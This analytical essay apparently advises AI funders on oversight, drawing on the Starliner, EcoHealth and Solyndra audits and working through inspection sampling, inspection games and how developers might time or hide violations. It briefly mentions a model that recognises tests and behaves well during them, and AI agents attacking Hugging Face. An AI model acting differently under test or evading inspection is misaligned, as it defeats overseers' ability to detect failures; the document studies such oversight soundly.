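SpaceX worked for NASA under the same kind of contract as Boeing. NASA certified its Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, and by June 2026 Crew Dragon had flown 12 operational missions for the agency. A hands-off contract therefore does not by itself make a spacecraft unsafe. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says* (2026) reports that SpaceX's contract had grown to $4.9 billion while Boeing's had shrunk to $3.7 billion.

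NASA did not watch both companies equally closely, which makes the comparison less clear. The inspector general found that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had flown before. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, conceded in 2020 that his staff had probably spent more time on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods than on Boeing's traditional ones. In his letter to NASA's staff, Isaacman likewise criticised the inconsistent use of insight and oversight, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). SpaceX also had the advantage of having flown a cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012.

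In April 2019 a SpaceX Crew Dragon exploded on the ground during a test of its escape engines. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX traced the explosion to a leaking valve and changed the design before astronauts flew the following year. The company's testing had exposed the fault, so the case provides little evidence that NASA would have found it.

When a funder has limited insight into a project, the result seems to depend mostly on the developer. A company that looks hard for its own faults can do well with little supervision, but if it doesn't, the funder may learn of the faults only when they cause trouble. NASA could not know in 2014 which company would look hard enough, and the older firm's reputation misled it. An AI funder that inspects a famous developer less often than a new one would be relying on reputation in the same way.

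### NIH and EcoHealth Alliance

In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research group in New York. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some of the experiments used chimeras, which are viruses made by putting the spike protein of one coronavirus, the part that attaches to cells, onto the body of another. The researchers wanted to know which bat viruses might be able to infect people.

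In 2016 NIH officials asked whether this work fell under a federal pause on funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. They decided it did not, but required the researchers to stop all experiments with any chimera that grew more than ten times as much as the virus it was based on, and to send NIH the data. The laboratory measured the growth itself, and NIH gave little guidance on how to comply.

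EcoHealth's report on the project's fifth year was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with a chimeric virus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH had renewed the grant in July 2019, before the report was due, so EcoHealth lost no money by filing it late.

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined a National Institutes of Health (NIH) coronavirus grant to EcoHealth Alliance in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023). NIH did not follow up on a report that EcoHealth owed until nearly two years after it was due, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). In July 2021 an NIH official wrote to EcoHealth about its reporting duties and asked for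 further records (Lauer, 2021), and the missing report arrived 11 days later. An automatic reminder in autumn 2019 might have produced it almost two years sooner.

After reading the report, NIH concluded that the research had produced a virus with enhanced growth and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. (The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic, according to NIH.)

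EcoHealth disputes much of this. It told the auditors that NIH had never asked for the late report, according to The Daily Wire's *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency And EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*. In 2021, it had argued that the relevant data were already in its previous yearly report, filed in April 2018, and that NIH had read that report and continued the funding. It also pointed out that the researchers had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which do not all come from infectious virus, and that the difference between the viruses had faded by the end of the experiment.

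EcoHealth's argument about measurement is serious, because the parties had not settled what to count when applying the tenfold limit, or on which day of the infection to count it. EcoHealth's other argument helps its own case but weakens NIH's, because if the 2018 report contained the warning, NIH had it on file for more than three years and did nothing.

The inspector general also found that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan laboratory, which would not hand them over. NIH's agreement was with EcoHealth, an American intermediary, so NIH relied on it to get the records. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, but did so improperly and had to reverse the decision. The audit of EcoHealth's spending questioned only $89,171 out of about $8 million, so someone who looked only at the accounts would have thought the project was in fairly good order.

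The HHS Office of Inspector General made 15 recommendations. One of them, that NIH define what it means by "immediate" notification, is still open in the federal database of such reports. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

### Solyndra

Solyndra is a useful test of how far a funder can rely on what a company tells it. Its failure was commercial, so it offers little evidence about safety testing.

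Solyndra made solar panels in California. In September 2009 the US Department of Energy approved a $535 million loan guarantee for its new factory, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. A federal bank made this loan, so the public would have carried the risk even without the guarantee. The department paid out more than $500 million in instalments over the next two years, and Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011.

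The US Department of Energy had substantial rights to examine Solyndra's finances and sales contracts before approving the loan guarantee, and it used outside analysts. Solyndra also had to certify facts about its business as it drew down the loan, much as an AI developer might have to certify its test results before receiving the next instalment of funding.

Some of these certifications were wrong. CleanTechnica's *Solyndra Misled DOE, Investigation Finds* (2015) reports that the inspector general concluded, after a four-year investigation, that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, both in its application and while it was drawing the loan. The company claimed $2.2 billion in orders, at least $700 million more than it had, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015).

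The Washington Times (2015) reported that Solyndra had also misled the market analysts and the credit rating agency. The analysts' and agency's reports would have looked to the department like independent confirmation, but they relied on the same false figures. Officials could have learned more by calling a few of Solyndra's customers and asking how many panels they still planned to buy.

The department missed warnings that did not depend on the company's honesty. About a week before the deal closed, an employee in the loan office told two senior officials that another of the department's reports forecast a cost of $2.50 per watt for rooftop solar systems in 2015. The projection for Solyndra's product was $3.19, 28% more. The inspector general thought this should have raised serious questions about whether the company could repay its debt, according to Power Magazine. Staff said they felt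 "tremendous pressure" to process applications. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the department's consultation with the Treasury was also rushed.

In March 2010, after Solyndra had begun to receive the loan, its auditors expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business. When the company ran short of cash in early 2011, the Department of Energy restructured the loan and allowed private investors who put in $75 million to be repaid before the taxpayer. Officials hoped that a finished factory would save at least part of the public's money, but the new repayment order made it harder for the government to recover anything when the company failed.

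The Justice Department decided not to bring criminal charges, according to the Washington Free Beacon (2015). In 2012 an independent review of the loan programme, led by the former Treasury official Herbert Allison, recommended appointing a chief risk officer to oversee the loans. The Energy Department created a separate division to manage their risks.

The department handled another solar company better in at least one respect, because officials enforced a condition of the lending. In 2011 they stopped lending to Abound Solar, which had missed its targets, after paying out about $70 million of a possible $400 million. Abound went bankrupt the next year. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Abound Solar Manufacturing, LLC* (2014) examines the guarantee.

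### Warnings that funders already had

The agencies differed in their rights, but none of them lacked information altogether:

| Case | Rights the funder held | Warning available | Who found the failure | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner, 2019 | To watch tests, read data and refuse certification | A simulation that stopped too early | Boeing and NASA engineers | During the flight |
| Starliner, 2024 | The same, plus limited access to simulator data | Overheating in tests; thruster failures on two flights | Crew and controllers, then investigators | More than four years after the first warning |
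| EcoHealth | To receive yearly reports, be told of fast-growing viruses and stop the work | An overdue report; possibly the results filed in 2018 | NIH, from the late report | Nearly two years after the due date |
| Solyndra | To check finances, use outside analysts and require certified statements | A lower price forecast; the auditors' doubts | Federal investigators | About six years after approval |

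Adding rights to the contracts would have helped in only some cases, such as with the Wuhan laboratory's records. NASA already had a right to the simulator data, NIH could have asked for its report the day it became overdue, and the energy department had the price forecast before it signed. This suggests that an AI funder should have a named official check each month which reports are late and which rights nobody has used. The checks are dull, and an understaffed agency will be tempted to drop them.

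NASA and the energy department also wanted the projects to succeed. An AI funder has the same conflict of interest when its ministers have promised a national model. NASA had a good reason to want a second crew capsule, since it would otherwise depend on one company, but it accepts that this aim influenced its engineering decisions. Competition between two providers can make it easier for a funder to drop one, as South Korea did in its AI contest, but only if the funder is willing to continue with the other alone.

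One can fairly object that all these findings rely on hindsight, because inspectors start from a known failure and can see which email mattered. A loan officer in 2009 may have received hundreds of messages about solar prices, some of them more optimistic. NASA also accepts many risks that never cause harm. The objection is weakest in the EcoHealth case, because nobody needs hindsight to see that a report is two years late. It is stronger for the price forecast, which could have turned out wrong. The thruster case falls in between, since the thrusters had failed on two flights but the capsule had landed safely both times.

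### How well the cases fit AI

Spacecraft engineers follow established test standards to qualify a thruster for a range of temperatures, and anyone with the test data can check whether it stays within that range. Developers of language models have not shown them to be safe within any comparable range of conditions. NASA misjudged an overheating thruster despite having a written limit and decades of experience, so a ministry that must first agree on a limit will probably find such judgements harder. Virus research also has established methods of measurement, yet the parties disagreed about what the tenfold limit meant.

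AI development also moves faster. Starliner's three flights took place over four and a half years, which gave engineers long periods to study the thrusters. A delay like the one at NIH would outlast the first contract in Japan's programme, which runs for about nineteen months, so the funder might read about a failure only after the developer had replaced the model. But shorter cycles also let a funder see within weeks whether a correction worked.

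An AI funder should have better records to work from than NASA had with Starliner. Starliner's service module burns up in the atmosphere after each flight, so engineers could not take the failed thrusters apart. The investigators asked for more frequent measurements during future missions. An AI developer can keep every transcript, save the model and repeat the same task hundreds of times, but this helps only if someone uses the records. NASA did not read the simulator data, even though there was far less of it than a year of agent transcripts would contain.

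The cases are least informative about failures that nobody notices. Inspectors cannot report on a failure that is still undiscovered, so any collection of past cases will contain too few of them. Everyone in the control room can see that a thruster has stopped working, and a bankruptcy is on the public record, but there is no such sign when an AI model has a capability that nobody has tested for.

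### Looking for a rate

These cases also cannot show how often a funder finds a failure, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Suppose that 100 funded projects each develop a serious fault. If the funder catches 90 of the faults in time, the other ten can still lead to ten damning reports, and each might read much the same as if the funder had caught only ten.

Successful projects don't show how well funders detect faults either. The energy department lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid it nine years early. No one conducted a four-year investigation into whether Tesla's application contained errors. The department's checks may have been good, or it may have been lucky in its borrower. To measure detection, an independent team would have to examine a random sample of projects, including successful ones, and compare the faults it found with those the funder had found.

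Some more modest audits count successes as well as failures. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients* covers a programme that gave about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients in fiscal 2022. NIH received only the other 28 reports, or 26%. An earlier audit had found that NIH did not know some of these reports were missing.

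This rate measures how many reports were received, not how many failures were detected. The reports deal mainly with how recipients spent the money, and EcoHealth was not in this group because it was an American organisation. Receiving a report also does not guarantee action. The HHS Office of Inspector General's earlier report, *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants*, found that NIH did not follow up on audit findings within the required six months.

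The figure means that NIH could have learned of at most about a quarter of the problems that were visible only in these reports, if recipients with problems were as likely to file as the rest. Recipients with something to hide were probably less likely to file.

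## Estimating the chance that a failure is found

Nobody has measured how often funders find safety failures in AI training, but a funder can calculate the chance that its arrangements would find one under stated assumptions. Every value in this table is an assumption, which a funder should replace when it has a better estimate.

| Input | Assumed value | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs in a year | 24 | The developer's plan, checked against the cluster's job records |
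| Faulty runs among them | 2 | Nobody can know in advance; try several values |
| Runs inspected | 4 | The funder's inspection budget |
| Chance that an inspector recognises a faulty run | 50% | An exercise with planted faults |
| Length of a run | 90 days | The developer's plan |
| Share of failures the developer knows of | 60% | Later searches of old transcripts for failures that staff missed |
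| Chance that the developer reports a failure it knows of | 50% | A comparison of its reports with failures that came to light in other ways |
| Chance that staff disclose such a failure | 10% | The same comparison, though cases will be few |

### Sampling the runs

An inspector can choose four runs out of 24 in 10,626 ways, which mathematicians write as C(24,4). In 7,315 of these, or C(22,4), all four runs are sound. The chance of picking at least one faulty run is therefore:

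1 − C(22,4)/C(24,4) = 1 − 7,315/10,626 ≈ 31%

The inspector must also recognise the fault. There is a 29.0% chance of picking exactly one faulty run and a 2.2% chance of picking both. An inspector who recognises each fault half the time will spot at least one of two faults 75% of the time, so the chance of finding a fault is:

(0.290 × 0.50) + (0.022 × 0.75) ≈ 16%

Sampling is much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. The chance of finding at least one faulty run would be 42% if there were six and 8% if there were only one.

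The funder could double the 16% to about 31% either by inspecting eight runs or by training inspectors to recognise every fault. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks eight of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency 80% of the time, so the chance of catching a particular deficient control is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The paper favours better recognition and targeting over more auditors on grounds of cost, since automated checks improve recognition almost for free. Software could spot a missing test result in a training programme, but it is less likely to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described.

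The three-year figure assumes that the deficiency stays in place and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. But a developer may replace a faulty model within a year, and an inspector who didn't understand a fault the first time may not understand it the third time either.

Targeting inspections can help more than either change. Suppose that only six of the 24 runs let a model use software tools, and that both faults are among them. Four inspections confined to those six, with the same inspectors, would have a 57% chance of finding at least one fault. If both faults were elsewhere, those inspections would find nothing, so the funder should keep at least one inspection for the other runs.

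All these figures assume that the developer lists its runs honestly. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that the inspected party may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws a sample. If the developer left both faulty runs off the list, an inspector sampling from it would have no chance of finding either. The funder should draw its sample from the cluster's job records where it can.

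### Timing the reviews

A 90-day run has about a 25% chance of including a yearly stage gate. If a failure occurs on a random date, the next gate is six months away on average and almost a year away at worst. Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days, so a funder that relied only on a yearly gate would usually wait longer.

The wait is longer if reviewers can miss the failure. If they recognise it half the time at each gate, they need two gates on average to find it, and the average wait rises to 18 months. With quarterly gates, the average wait would be four and a half months.

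A developer that wants to hide something can choose its moment. If it knows that inspectors come in the middle and at the end of the year, it can start just after either visit and have six months before the next. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe a way to shorten this with one visit at a random date and a full inspection at the end of the year. The inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and visits on this day:

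365 × (1 − e<sup>−U</sup>)

If U is 0.5, for example, the visit takes place on day 144. No visit is later than day 231, because the year-end inspection would soon follow. If each inspection is certain to find the violation, this method keeps the average delay to at most 1/e of the year, or about 4.4 months, whenever the developer chooses to start the violation. An accidental failure on a random date would take 3.6 months to find on average, compared with 3.0 months under the fixed schedule, which seems a small drawback.

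However, the result holds only if the developer fixes its plans at the start of the year. If it can wait for the random visit and start its violation the next day, it will have an average of 7.6 months before the year-end inspection, which is worse for the funder than the fixed schedule. The funder can prevent this by never letting the developer know that the year's visits are over.

### Combining the channels

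A funder may hear of a failure from an inspection, from the developer or from a member of staff. If the developer knows of the failure and the three channels are independent, the funder misses it only when all three fail:

1 − (0.84 × 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 62%

If the developer doesn't know, neither it nor its staff can report anything, and only the 16% from inspection remains. When the developer knows of 60% of failures, the overall chance is:

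(0.60 × 62%) + (0.40 × 16%) ≈ 44%

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are guesses too.

| Input | Range tried | Overall chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection finds it | 5% to 31% | 36% to 54% |
| The developer knows of it | 30% to 90% | 30% to 58% |
| The developer reports it, if known | 20% to 80% | 30% to 57% |
| Staff disclose it, if known | 0% to 30% | 41% to 49% |

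The overall chance depends most on whether the developer knows about a failure and whether it reports it, mainly because these two inputs are so uncertain. The overall chance is 23% with both at the bottom of their ranges and 78% with both at the top. But raising the inspection input by ten percentage points would add about seven points to the total, compared with about five for either of the developer's inputs and between two and three for staff disclosure. Inspection adds more because it is the only one of the three channels that can find a failure the developer has missed.

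But the calculation probably overstates the chance that inspection finds a failure. It assumes that an outsider has the same 16% chance of finding a failure whether the developer's engineers know about it or have overlooked it. If the chance is actually 5% for overlooked failures, the total falls from 44% to 39%.

If outside testers found 30% of failures, whether or not the developer knew of them, the chance of finding an overlooked failure would rise from 16% to 41%, and the overall chance from 44% to 61%. The 30% is another guess, and it would be too high for a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

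The channels are also unlikely to be independent. A company that hides failures from its funder may also keep poor records and frighten its staff. Suppose that half of all developers are candid and half are secretive:

| | Candid developer | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection finds the failure | 24% | 8% |
| The developer reports it | 90% | 10% |
| Staff disclose it | 15% | 5% |
| At least one channel works | 94% | 21% |

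The individual channels have the same averages as before, and the combined chance of finding a known failure falls only slightly, from 62% to 57%. But a funder works with one developer at a time and can't be sure whether that developer is secretive. If it is, the chance would be far below 57%.

### When concealment pays

The estimate so far assumes that the developer reports half the failures it knows of, whatever the funder does. In practice, a penalty or a stricter inspection might change the share it reports. Game theorists study this choice with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following the rules. Dresher's early study was written for arms control. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, survey later applications, including financial auditing and environmental protection. They treat an inspection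 as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate. According to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspector's main aim is to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them quickly and with high probability.

Concealing a failure leaves a developer worse off on average when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. The penalty is everything the developer loses if the funder finds out, including any of the gain it has to give back.

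For example, a developer might know that two of its 24 runs were faulty and stand to gain $10 million by hiding this, because its next tranche would arrive on time. Only inspection or staff disclosure could then reveal the faults, with a combined chance of 1 − (0.84 × 0.90), or about 24%. The 62% from the previous calculation doesn't apply because it includes the developer's own report. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $10 million divided by 0.244, or about $41 million, whereas using 62% by mistake would give only about $16 million.

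If the contract limits the penalty to $30 million, the chance of detection has to exceed one in three. With the same inspectors and the same chance of staff disclosure, the funder would need to inspect seven runs a year instead of the planned four. It may need still more towards the end of the programme, when it has less money left to withhold. Alternatively, it could reduce the gain from concealment by extending the deadline for a developer that reported promptly. If this halved the gain to $5 million, a penalty of about $20.5 million would be enough with the original four inspections.

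Timing also affects deterrence. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the violator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. Suppose concealment is worth $2 million a month and the year-end inspection is certain to find it. Without any other visit, the penalty must exceed $24 million to deter the developer. One visit in the middle of the year reduces this threshold to $12 million, and one at a random date reduces it to about $8.8 million, provided that the developer cannot wait until after the visit to start concealing.

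Larger penalties may not reduce violations if the funder is free to decide each time whether to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", because in equilibrium a larger penalty reduces the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. Suppose that an inspection costs the funder $100,000, always finds a concealed failure, and is worth $2 million to the funder when it does. The funder will inspect only if it thinks the chance of concealment is at least 5%. If the developer gains $10 million from concealing a failure and faces a $40 million penalty when caught, the equilibrium is a 25% chance of inspection and a 5% chance of concealment. Doubling the penalty halves the chance of inspection to 12.5% but leaves the chance of concealment at 5%. Researchers have debated whether the paradox holds when the same parties meet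 repeatedly, as a funder and developer do.

A funder can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to an inspection rate and keeping to it even when it expects to find nothing. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. A budget reserved for inspections would make the commitment more believable.

Penalties cannot deter failures that nobody knows of, because a developer that has not noticed a dangerous capability is not weighing a gain against a penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise separate inspection games from quality control and accidents, where no opponent acts strategically. Penalties can still deter a developer from choosing not to look. If a required test costs $2 million and an inspector would notice 80% of the time that it was skipped, any penalty above $2.5 million makes skipping it unprofitable, though the developer may still have no reason to run it well.

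### Developers who count the visits

A developer can often work out how many inspections the funder has left. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has *m* visits to spread over *n* periods while the other side counts them. If being caught ends the violations but brings no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of dates equally likely. With four visits in 12 months, the chance of a visit in the first month is 4/12, or 33%. With a further penalty, the chance of a visit in the next period is:

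s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b<sup>m−i</sup> for i from 0 to m

Here *b* is the penalty divided by the gain from a successful violation. When the penalty equals the gain, *b* is 1 and the first month's chance is 232/794, or 29%. The inspector saves slightly more visits for later in the year.

von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it violates freely. A funder that happened to use its fourth visit in August would leave the developer unobserved until January. One of the extensions he suggests is an agreement that fixes the overall frequency of inspections and leaves their number open. The funder could, for instance, roll a die each month and visit on a five or a six. It would still make four visits a year on average and no month would ever be safe, but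 in about one year in 15 it would have to pay for seven or more.

The developer's beliefs about the chance of detection matter as much as the inspection schedule. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. It points out that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would come to think detection less likely, so the possibility of detection stops deterring them unless they sometimes see others caught. The same presumably applies to companies, so if a funder never reports finding anything, developers may conclude that its inspections are unlikely to catch them.

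The paper also warns that expecting an audit gives the inspected party a reason to tamper with the record the auditor will examine, if it can access that record and doubts that anyone would detect the tampering. A developer that stores the only copy of its test logs is in a similar position, and the funder can change that by keeping a copy or a fingerprint of each file.

Competitors in a contest might help find failures. *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* models two rivals for a prize and a controller who asks the loser whether the winner cheated. In the model, asking the loser reduces both cheating and the number of tests the controller needs. But AI teams rarely see one another's training runs, so a losing team would often have little to report.

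### False alarms and missing data

The calculations so far assume that inspectors never mistake a sound run for a faulty one. Real tests produce both this error and the opposite one, in which a faulty run passes as sound. Rothenstein and Zamir, who model an inspector checking a plant for pollution, attribute such mistakes partly to measurement error and partly to conditions such as the weather.

When faults are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. A random sample of four runs contains on average 3.67 sound runs and 0.33 faulty ones. If inspectors wrongly flag 5% of sound runs and correctly flag 50% of faulty ones, they will raise 0.18 false alarms and 0.17 genuine ones per sample. Slightly more than half of their alarms would be false, and officials might start to ignore them. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they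 would then miss more real faults. Avenhaus and Krieger note that as the rate of false alarms approaches zero, the rate of missed violations generally approaches 100%. The funder therefore has to balance false alarms against missed faults, and it can accept more false alarms if the first response to each is only a repeat test.

The lack of measured detection rates is harder to deal with. A funder could start by planting 20 known faults, such as a missing test or an altered threshold, in copies of old records with the developer's help, and counting how many its inspectors found. If they found ten, the true rate at which they recognise such faults could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With the other inputs unchanged, this would put the overall chance of finding a failure between 39% and 49%.

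Such an exercise would be cheap, and the funder could repeat it each year to narrow the range. It would provide little evidence of how often a developer reports what it knows, because the developer would have agreed to take part. It also couldn't measure how well inspectors recognise unforeseen kinds of failure, since nobody would know how to plant them.
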